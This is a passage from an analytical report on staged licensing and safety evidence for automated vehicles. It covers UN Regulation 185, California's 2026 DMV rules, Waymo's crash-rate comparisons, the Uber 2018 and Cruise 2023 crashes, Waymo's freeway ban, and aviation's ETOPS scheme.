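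### Whether experience in one condition counts in another

In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Sivak and Schoettle (2015) favoured a licensing test for self-driving cars but objected to the usual argument for graduated licensing. Young drivers get graduated licences because practice in easy conditions makes them better drivers in harder ones. They argued that a self-driving car either has the hardware and software to handle a situation or does not, and that if it does not, experience in other situations will not help.

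The proposal makes an exception for manufacturers who choose to limit the conditions in which their cars drive. A company might be confident in its car except in snow and at night. The car could pass a test for all other conditions and receive a provisional licence that excludes those two. After an update, it could take an unrestricted test for a full licence.

The objection is too absolute for today's machines. Ability comes in degrees, and a car may handle snow well on most days and badly on a few. Learning can also carry over, as in the Toyota Research Institute's trials, where robots that had practised many tasks needed fewer demonstrations to learn a new one. But a regulator cannot count on learning to carry over in any particular case, since the software that stopped at crosswalks hit pedestrians elsewhere.

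Licensing in stages can limit harm and inform the regulator even if the machine learns nothing. Suppose that a hidden fault injures someone once in 10,000 crossings on average, and that each robot makes ten crossings a day. A fleet of 1,000 robots would injure about one person a day, or 30 people if the makers kept it running for the month they took to find the fault. Ten robots would injure about one person every 100 days, but they would have a 41% chance of completing a 90-day stage without an injury, and the manager would then move them to the next stage with the fault undetected. An intermediate stage with 100 robots would probably expose the fault within a few weeks, with a tenth as many injuries per day as the full fleet.

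The claim about information is only partly right. Supervised crossings of a dry ramp are good evidence about unsupervised crossings of the same dry ramp, if the attendant's presence does not change how people or the robot behave. Neither the regulator nor the robot learns anything about ice from these crossings. Stages that remove supervision or enlarge a fleet can therefore rely on the existing record, while a stage that adds a new condition needs evidence from that condition. If the campus manager wants the ramp robot to work after dark, the attendant should walk beside it again for the first weeks of night work, however good its daytime record.

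## Approval and staged permits for road vehicles

On public roads, governments decide when a car may drive unsupervised. In the European Union and many other places, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and each state decides who may operate driverless ones. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) points out that these systems carry different risks. Type approval relies mainly on tests and documents from before the sale, while self-certification relies on reports that reach the regulator afterwards. The newest rules for automated driving require both kinds of evidence, and some also grant authority in stages.

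### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UNECE forum that writes vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving systems under separate treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, and it does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start putting some or all of the regulation into national law, and must give a written reason if it decides it cannot.

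Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

Under the rules, an automated car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but no single test or figure is enough to determine whether it does. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely less on strict pass marks than on the company's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in use.

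Auditors examine the manufacturer's safety management system, which covers the car's whole life. They look at the company more than the car, checking, for example, who can stop a software release when an engineer reports a fault. The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulator is credible. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor and report on their performance, and each car must carry a device that stores safety data.

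Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's paragraphs on testing. The manufacturer must explain how it chose its test scenarios, which must include normal driving, situations that need prompt action to avoid a crash, and faults in the car. The manufacturer also chooses a measure of how well the tests cover the operational domain and sets a target for it. Assessors judge the results of all three test methods together, so simulation can fill a gap in the track tests. They can reject a safety case that lacks reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the edge of the domain.

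Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, adds that miles driven do not count as evidence under the regulation. The paragraphs it quotes would make it hard for a company to win approval with mileage alone, but they do not rule out mileage as evidence, and road tests are one of the three required kinds of test.

### One claim and its evidence

A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes two standards that guide this work. UL 4600 sets out a case covering the vehicle, its infrastructure and the processes behind it, and ISO 5083 focuses on design and testing. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), written for Britain's transport department, requires, in addition to test reports, an argument that the evidence as a whole is complete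 enough to support the claim.

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle through a town at 10 metres per second. Its broad claim is that the shuttle drives this route at least as safely as a competent person. One of the narrower claims is that, when pedestrians step out 15 metres or more ahead, the shuttle hits one at most once in a million miles. The company supports this claim with three pieces of evidence:

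| What the company has to show | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians step out like this about once in 1,000 miles | 100 cases in 100,000 miles of recordings from the route | The recordings come from the school holidays |
| The shuttle can stop within 15 metres | Track tests: 5 metres before the brakes take hold, then 10 metres of braking | The track was dry |
| It fails to brake in time at most once in 1,000 cases | 3,000 staged cases with a dummy and no collisions | The dummy is easier to detect than a child in dark clothes |

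One in 1,000 times one in 1,000 is one in a million, so the arithmetic supports the claim. The assessor has to look for weaknesses. If rain halves the braking rate, the shuttle needs 25 metres to stop. The company could slow it to 7.5 metres per second in the rain, which brings the stopping distance back to 15 metres. It could also exclude rain from the operational domain, but then it would have to show that something reliably detects rain.

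The case remains useful after approval because it contains the figures the company relies on. If the shuttle's records show pedestrians stepping out once in 200 miles, the risk may be five times what the company claimed, and the regulator can act before anyone is hurt.

Regulators are looking for other early warnings of this kind. In October 2026, GlobalAutoRegs listed a European Commission presentation that tested several on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it rates a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The data came from human drivers, though, and automated cars may show different signs before they crash.

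### When the developer writes the case

The company that wants approval also chooses the claims, the tests and the coverage target, so it has a strong incentive to find its own case convincing and may overlook dangers. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had a safety case when a fire destroyed it over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the case had missed the dangers behind the fire, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe.

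Supporters of letting a company write its own safety case usually argue that nobody else knows the software well enough, and that an outside assessor needs to find only one broken link to reject the case. Outside review is a fair defence against weak evidence, but a less convincing one against a hazard the company never thought of, because the case then contains no claim for the assessor to challenge. Prescribed tests also require trust in the manufacturer. After certification scandals at Japanese carmakers in 2024, Japan's transport ministry added sample tests of production vehicles, which began in April 2026.

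Much therefore depends on the assessor, and standards can vary under the UN system. According to UNECE, when Switzerland asked which authorities must meet the regulation's competence requirements, Britain replied that only the one granting the approval must. Countries that accept the approval rely on that authority's judgement. Britain has also identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions that match no requirement. In November 2026, a UNECE working group submitted a guidance document meant to make assessments more consistent. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) treats the rules as a beginning, not as final proof that the technology works.

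### California's three steps

Under the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, a company first tests its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, and finally applies to deploy them commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a minimum of 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy autonomous vehicles, which the state had previously banned. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permits from the California Public Utilities Commission.

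A well-funded company can drive the required miles quickly. Twenty-five cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile phase in 20 days. The mileage is weak evidence of safety, because even after 50,000 miles without a crash, the cars' crash rate could be far above the human rate.

A company must also start again with a safety driver to extend driverless testing to a new operational domain, much as the campus attendant returns for the ramp robot's first weeks of night work. Testing permits last two years. The DMV had proposed one year but agreed to two after the industry objected.

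If a problem appears, the DMV can restrict a company without banning it. It can limit:

- the number of vehicles in the fleet
- the places where they drive
- their speed
- the weather in which they operate

These limits let the DMV match the restriction to the evidence. After a series of crashes in fog, for instance, it could bar the cars from driving in fog but let them continue in clear weather. It must lift a restriction once the company has dealt satisfactorily with the problem. The DMV can also suspend a permit immediately if the vehicles pose an imminent hazard. Under earlier rules, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023.

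Police officers can now report a driverless car's traffic violations in a formal notice to its manufacturer, which has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, or 24 hours in urgent cases. This gives the regulator some evidence that originates outside the company. Local emergency officials can also close an area to automated vehicles, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of being notified.

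### The reasons for 50,000 miles

According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the mileage figure for light vehicles reflects the testing data of companies that had already received driverless permits. The figure for heavy vehicles reflects how far fleets had driven in other states. This figure is higher because lorries travel longer routes at higher speeds. Low-speed vehicles on limited routes need fewer miles.

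So the state asked new applicants for about as many miles as earlier successful applicants had driven, rather than calculating the mileage needed to support a particular safety claim. That is a sensible way to get enough data for a review, but it would justify the figure as a measure of safety only if the earlier applicants' cars had proved safe and the new applicants' cars resembled them.

The companies objected for other reasons. Stack AV, which develops automated lorries, called the thresholds arbitrary and unfair to heavy vehicles. Volvo Autonomous Solutions considered them too rigid for freight and wanted the state to approve particular corridors according to risk. The DMV kept the thresholds but let lorry developers meet part of the requirement in other states, on roads that resemble the intended ones in type, speed, climate and signs. It also agreed that mileage alone does not fully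 represent safety, and pointed to the other evidence it collects, such as safety cases and reports of crashes and hard braking.

A company submits only a description of its safety case to the DMV. The description must explain how the company's evidence supports its claims about hardware faults, the limits of the design, AI, cybersecurity and operations. The company does not have to send the evidence, which the DMV considered too technical and voluminous. The DMV also dropped a plan to make companies report important changes to the safety case within ten business days. It can ask for more information and hire outside experts to review a case, so the strength of the review will depend on how often it does so.

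### Why disengagement reports ended

For years, California's DMV published how often each company's test cars disengaged, meaning that they left automated mode or a safety driver took over. The DMV ended these reports because many disengagements were routine or precautionary, and it could learn little about safety from them. The reports also made cautious companies look worse, because a company that told its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt would report more disengagements than one with identical cars that told them to wait.

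Companies now report a takeover during testing only if the driver responded to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. For driverless cars, they instead report immobilisations, such as a car stuck in traffic until someone moves it. The new reports should contain far fewer irrelevant events, but they leave more to the company's judgement. Suppose a car predicts that a child will wait at the kerb, but the child steps out and the safety driver brakes. Every sensor and computer worked as designed, so the company might decide that there was no malfunction to report. The old count would have included this takeover, but would not have distinguished it from hundreds of harmless ones.

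### Other American states

California is unusually strict. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in nine states and the District of Columbia as of January 2026 and finds three main approaches. Georgia and North Carolina require little more than registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with the police, a formal self-certification and reports after deployment. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require permission before a vehicle operates.

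Permit requirements vary widely, however. The District of Columbia still requires a safety driver, while Texas, which began requiring permits in September 2025, asks for little beyond basics such as a recording device and does not define an operational domain. Wyoming encourages companies to notify the authorities before they arrive but does not require it.

A permit could also cap the size of a fleet, which would limit the harm a fault could do before it is found. The cap has to be fairly low to work as a stage. A fleet of 5,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover ten times the mileage of a Californian testing phase for light vehicles in one day. The permit would also need a condition for raising the cap, such as a crash rate below a certain figure.

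### Federal rules in the United States

No federal agency approves an automated car before sale, and NHTSA's safety standards don't explicitly address fully driverless systems. NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls after the cars are on the road. A company can ask for an exemption from a standard, but Ahsan and colleagues consider the exemptions too limited for large commercial fleets.

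NHTSA has studied how 81 of its standards could apply to automated vehicles. In 2026, it proposed changes to the standards on gear selection and brakes, but it had not adopted the changes as of early July. Such changes would make it easier to sell a car without a pedal or gear lever, but would not test how well the car drives. NHTSA has also begun to rewrite its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and behavioural skills. The public can comment until 31 July 2027, so the final version probably won't be out soon.

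### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard for self-driving vehicles at that of a careful and competent human driver. It allows the government to authorise vehicles as self-driving and to license the companies that operate them without a driver. The full system is not due until the second half of 2027, but a separate permit for automated passenger services became available in 2026. The permit can last up to five years, and a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. London's first robotaxi service did not use this route, so its launch provides no evidence about how well the permits work.

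HORIBA MIRA's report for the government proposed dividing the safety case for low-speed automated vehicles in two. The manufacturer would argue that the vehicle is sound, and the operator would argue that it is safe in a particular place. A shuttle that moves to another town could keep the manufacturer's case but would need a new one from the operator. This is a good division as long as someone checks that the two cases are compatible. For example, if the manufacturer assumes that the route has no steep hills, the operator has to know that.

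In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 car models, one for congested traffic in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other for expressways in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Cities have separately granted robotaxi permits. Beijing, for example, moved the safety operator from the driver's seat to the passenger seat before allowing cars with no operator on board. China's new mandatory standard builds on the UN draft with more detailed provisions. Ahsan and colleagues see the European Union, China, Japan and Australia converging on scenario tests, safety cases and approvals for a stated operational domain.

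### What regulators learn about a car's environment model

Mileage is fairly good evidence that a car predicts common situations correctly. If a test fleet passes one traffic light per mile and misjudges one light in 1,000, it will make about 50 mistakes in a 50,000-mile phase, and the safety drivers will probably notice many of them. The same distance provides almost no evidence about rare conditions. If the cars meet black ice on average once in 100,000 miles, there is a 61% chance that they won't meet any during the phase. A car that predicts a normal grip on ice would then have the same record as one that slows down.

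Safety cases can cover rare conditions because the company can stage them on a track or in a simulator. But the coverage figures depend on the company's own list of conditions. Suppose it lists four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five types of road, six kinds of road user and eight manoeuvres, which makes 2,880 combinations. If it tests 2,736 of them, it can report 95% coverage, even though the missing 144 could be every case of rain at night on three of the five types of road. If black ice is not among the four kinds of weather, even 100% coverage would not include it. Engineers who forgot ice when they trained the car may well forget it again when they write the list, so the gap in the car's environment model would not appear in the safety case.

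The problem is harder with end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network handles everything from perception to the choice of action. In October 2026, Japan raised concerns at UNECE that such systems are difficult to examine and that investigators may struggle to reproduce their decisions or find the cause of a crash. The Netherlands suggested regulating how companies manage their AI, which would avoid a new approval for each model update. Updates would be faster, but the regulator would know even less about the model currently in the car.

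Some operating reports contain more direct evidence. When a Californian test car brakes hard, the company has to report what kind of object triggered the braking, how far away it was and how fast the car was approaching it. Repeated hard braking for cyclists at short range would suggest that the car detects them late or predicts their movements badly. But the requirement covers only roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, which leaves out many streets where people walk and cycle. The DMV can also request information about particular incidents. It could ask what the car predicted in the seconds before each one and compare that with what happened, as a manager can check the ramp robot's confidence against the porter's record of rescues.

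## The operating record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have covered enough miles for researchers to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers. On city streets, cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and an outside study found the same. Yet in November 2026 California barred the same cars from driving themselves on its freeways because they kept entering construction zones. A fleet can have this problem and still have a low crash rate, because the rate averages over all the conditions the fleet drives in, while an error in a car's environment model may matter in only one kind of place.

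### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in about 182 crashes in which someone reported an injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. They were in 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. If one treats the human rate as exactly known, the 95% interval for the reduction is 79% to 85% for all injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones.

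These totals include every crash that a Waymo car was in, whoever caused it. The reduction in injury crashes varies a good deal by type:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
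| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, after another collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The methods come from several peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It reports that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, with an interval of 87% to 99%, and did not do significantly worse than people in any type of crash.

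The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. Between 2021 and 2024, 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes met that standard, including doubtful cases, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

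The study also explains why front-to-rear crashes fell least. In those involving two vehicles, the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead twice, and another driver hit the Waymo car from behind 13 times. Better software can prevent most crashes of the first kind but can do little about inattentive drivers behind the car.

### Choosing the human rate

The two comparisons find almost the same percentage reduction in injury crashes, but their crash rates differ widely. Teoh and colleagues count 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo's own comparison gives 0.67 and 3.77. Waymo counts any alleged injury in its own crashes, including minor ones that Teoh and colleagues left out. It also adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes to the human rate.

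The choice of crash rate for human drivers matters more in San Francisco. IIHS puts it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo at 6.71, more than five times as high. Some of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for the about 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Much of the rest probably arises because IIHS used a rate for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

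IIHS found that Waymo had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds than human drivers in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests this figure may reflect inconsistent reporting. Even under a harsh comparison, which uses Waymo's higher count of its own injury crashes and the lower human rate from IIHS, Waymo's injury crash rate in the city is 47% lower.

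Other differences between robotaxis and ordinary cars are harder to correct for. Both comparisons use human rates that exclude freeways. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo also had a larger share of its crashes in the dark (41%, compared with 27%). Without mileage by speed limit and time of day, nobody can tell how much these differences affect the result. Waymo's comparison uses human rates from the same cities, so it accounts for much of the local weather, but none of those cities gets appreciable snow, so the record gives no evidence about driving in it.

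Robotaxis also often drive with nobody inside who could be injured. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared driverless crashes from several companies with human ones. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars probably explain less of Waymo's overall advantage, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and most of those crashes are counted whether or not anyone was in the Waymo.

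Waymo supplies the mileage for both its own comparison and the IIHS one, and it writes its own crash reports, which limits the independence of even the IIHS study. The wording of crash reports can affect how a crash is classified. When Jang used a language model to classify companies' crash narratives, the model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Public data makes it easier to check the calculations than the reports themselves.

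### Deaths and professional drivers

Philip Koopman, the safety specialist who objects to relying on driving tests, told The New Republic that nobody yet has enough data to compare deaths, and that Waymo would need about a billion miles. His objection is fair, because at the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet would be expected to have only about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of three or fewer over that distance. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, but it comes mostly from crashes that people survived.

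Average drivers are also an easy standard in one respect, because they include drunk, tired and distracted people. The group Impact NYC instead compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers and claimed that Waymo has a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths, though fewer injury crashes overall. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects the claim outright. The federal reports use a different injury scale from the police, and there are so few serious crashes that reclassifying a handful could change the result. Waymo says that no public data cover taxi and ride-hailing drivers well enough for a full comparison.

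### Companies that do not publish mileage

Much less is known about other operators. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all remaining companies, with and without safety drivers. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't convert the other companies' counts into comparable crash rates.

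*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in San Francisco. The comparison covered a short period for which mileage the companies had reported to a state regulator was available, about three-quarters of a million miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo. A permit justified by Waymo's record might therefore be a mistake for another company.

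Jang compared the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one car turns across another's path, made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. In more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car was about eight times as likely to be in front as behind. These patterns help show where the cars are weak or strong, but a fleet could have a favourable mix and still crash too often.

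### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change, it discarded her earlier positions and started predicting her path again, often as if she were standing still. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

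She was in fact walking steadily into the car's lane. According to the final report, the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent needless braking at false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. A simple calculation shows that it would have hit her at under 20 miles per hour if it had started slowing by 7 metres per second squared when the software recognised the danger.

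Uber's car was at an early stage of authority, testing on public roads with a safety driver. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Its system also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while the software drove. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety plan before such tests.

Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing there. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. This stage of testing was supposed to keep a wrong prediction from being fatal, but Uber had weakened the safeguards that the stage relied on.

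### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. The engineering firm Exponent later found that the software had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact. The software was designed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so the car started moving again.

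After a driverless car hit a woman, it dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet while pulling over, at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked her. Pulling over was meant to be the safe response after a crash, but it was dangerous here because the car's model of its environment no longer included her.

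Cruise was allowed to do much more than Uber had been. It could carry paying passengers across San Francisco at any hour with nobody at the wheel. In August, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, California's DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while officials investigated, and it agreed.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, but left its permit to test with safety drivers in place. The order cited an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation. According to the DMV, the video that Cruise showed officials at a meeting the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned the dragging that followed. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video only ten days after the meeting.

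Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. An inquiry that Cruise and its owner General Motors commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that staff had intended to let the video "speak for itself", but connection problems probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. No one from Cruise pointed out the dragging, which more than 100 employees already knew about. The inquiry found poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not establish that staff had set out to deceive anyone.

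For a regulator, the omission matters almost as much as the crash. An official who saw only the first stop would reasonably have concluded that another driver caused the collision and that the Cruise car braked as well as it could. What happened afterwards revealed the fault in the software. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

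### Waymo on California's freeways, 2026

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway trips. Its June recall report described more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars and resumed freeway trips by 30 July with an update meant to improve scene recognition and routing, KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported.

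On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame. The software apparently treated the closed road as usable, but the public accounts don't explain why. The cars may have missed the closure markers, misinterpreted them, or recognised the closure and still planned a route through it. Only the first two would clearly be errors in the environment model. Waymo's fix that summer had covered both recognition and routing, which suggests that the company had found more than one problem.

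The road was in fact closed, and the DMV describes the zone as active. Waymo stresses that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The next day, one of its cars met a traffic break on Interstate 280, a manoeuvre in which police vehicles hold back the traffic behind them. The car tried to pass, and an officer swerved in front to slow it. A driver who understood the manoeuvre would have seen that the gap ahead was deliberate, but software that tracked only the vehicles could have treated it as open road.

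The cars had full authority to operate commercially without a safety driver, including on freeways. On 11 November the DMV barred driverless freeway operation. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both the deployment and the driverless-testing permit. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that "recurring incursions" had continued despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions after the May incidents, and that freeway operation posed an imminent hazard.

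Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets too, although California's order did not apply there. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Driverless trips on other streets continue, as do freeway tests with a "trained autonomous specialist" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) in the car. The DMV wants proof that the system can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction. As of 18 November it had given no timetable.

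The DMV returned Waymo to the supervised stage on freeways but did not change its authority elsewhere. This demotion by condition fits the evidence better than suspending the whole permit would have.

### A good average and a repeated error

Potter notes that Waymo relied on its safety record in earlier disputes. Waymo now reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Those figures are good evidence about city streets, but they do little to settle the DMV's concern about freeways. The human crash rates used for comparison exclude freeways, and the IIHS study covers a period before Waymo offered driverless freeway trips.

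The crash rate also excludes incursions that end without a collision. Suppose a car drives for a mile through a closed work zone and hits nobody. That mile adds to the distance driven but not to the number of crashes, so the error slightly lowers the fleet's crash rate even though it could have killed a worker.

Even when such errors cause injuries, the average injury rate may hardly change. Suppose a fleet with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles starts driving on roads where it meets a confusing kind of closure once every 100,000 miles. It drives into every one, and one incursion in 50 injures someone. This adds 0.2 injury crashes per million miles, for a total of 0.87, which is still 77% below the human rate of 3.77. But the software has failed at every such closure, and the people working there bear nearly all the added risk.

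Human drivers' mistakes are less connected to one another. One driver misreads a closure because he is tired and another because he is on the phone, while the next hundred drive past correctly. Three Waymos entering one closure on the same day look much more like a single fault in their shared software than three separate lapses, and each additional car running that software adds to the danger until someone fixes the fault.

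Reducing the authority of a fleet with fewer injuries overall than human drivers may lead to more injuries, because more dangerous human drivers may take over the trips it gives up. That would be a serious argument against removing Waymo from city streets. It is a weaker argument against restricting the cars on freeways, where the published comparisons don't show that they are safer than human drivers, and where a safety driver can supervise while the company fixes the fault.

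### How often such errors happen

Case reports can show how an error happened. The NTSB traced Uber's failure to a classification process that kept resetting the predicted path, and Exponent traced Cruise's to software that located a collision on the wrong side of the car. A crash rate would not have revealed either fault. But calculating how often an error occurs also requires knowing how many similar situations the cars handled correctly, which a single case can't show.

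When Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The range is wide because the company had only one such case. Even at the higher frequency, the fault would be very hard to detect in an average crash rate, since human drivers at the IIHS rate would have 15 injury crashes in 10 million miles and 149 in 100 million.

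Waymo's count of a dozen or more incursions has the same limitation. Its cars entered more than one in a hundred closures if they had encountered 1,000 by then, but only about one in 8,000 if they had encountered 100,000. To know whether the software is worse than a human driver or only more closely watched, the DMV would need to know how many closures of each type the cars encountered and how often people drive into them.

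The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Some drew attention because someone was badly hurt, and the traffic break did because another driver filmed it. If a car entered an empty work zone at three in the morning, the incident might be recorded only in the company's logs. Public reports could therefore rise because more people carry cameras, or fall because a company stops looking for incidents.

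A repair is also hard to verify without knowing how many closures the cars encountered. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without an incursion to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. Those closures would have to include the kinds that the software mishandled before, because success at sites the cars had always handled well would not show that the repair worked.

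## Staged authority in aviation

Aviation regulators can usually calculate a failure rate, which California cannot do for closed roads. Airlines report how many hours their engines run and how often one stops, so a regulator can set a limit on the rate of engine failure. Records like these supported two long-running schemes of staged authority, one for flying twin-engine airliners far from any airport and one for landing automatically in fog. Regulators now want to bring drones and machine learning into the same system, but the failures of software that learns from data are harder to define and count.

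### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

For decades, an American airline needed special permission to fly a two-engine airliner more than 60 minutes from an airport. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had assumed that two-engine aircraft were less safe than those with three or four engines, especially over long distances. Very reliable two-engine airliners entered service in the 1980s and undermined that assumption. In 1985 the FAA began to approve routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, measured at the aircraft's one-engine cruising speed. Airlines call the scheme ETOPS, for extended operations.

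Airlines had a strong financial reason to apply. According to EncycloReader, TWA flew the first 120-minute service, from Boston to Paris, in February 1985. Its Boeing 767 burned 7,000 pounds less fuel per hour than a three-engine Lockheed TriStar on the same route. TWA spent $2.6 million on each of its 767s to meet the requirements.

Under ETOPS, the manufacturer needs approval for the combination of aircraft and engine, and the airline needs approval for its own maintenance, crews and routes. Pilots fly the aircraft throughout, so no authority passes to an autonomous agent. The scheme is therefore good evidence about staging as a method, but it provides little evidence about how to judge a machine's decisions.

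For approval based on service experience, FAA's *Appendix K* requires the world fleet to complete at least 250,000 engine-hours. The FAA may accept fewer if the manufacturer has relevant experience with the engine on another aircraft, but a significant portion must come from the new one. The limit on engine shutdowns becomes stricter as the permitted diversion gets longer:

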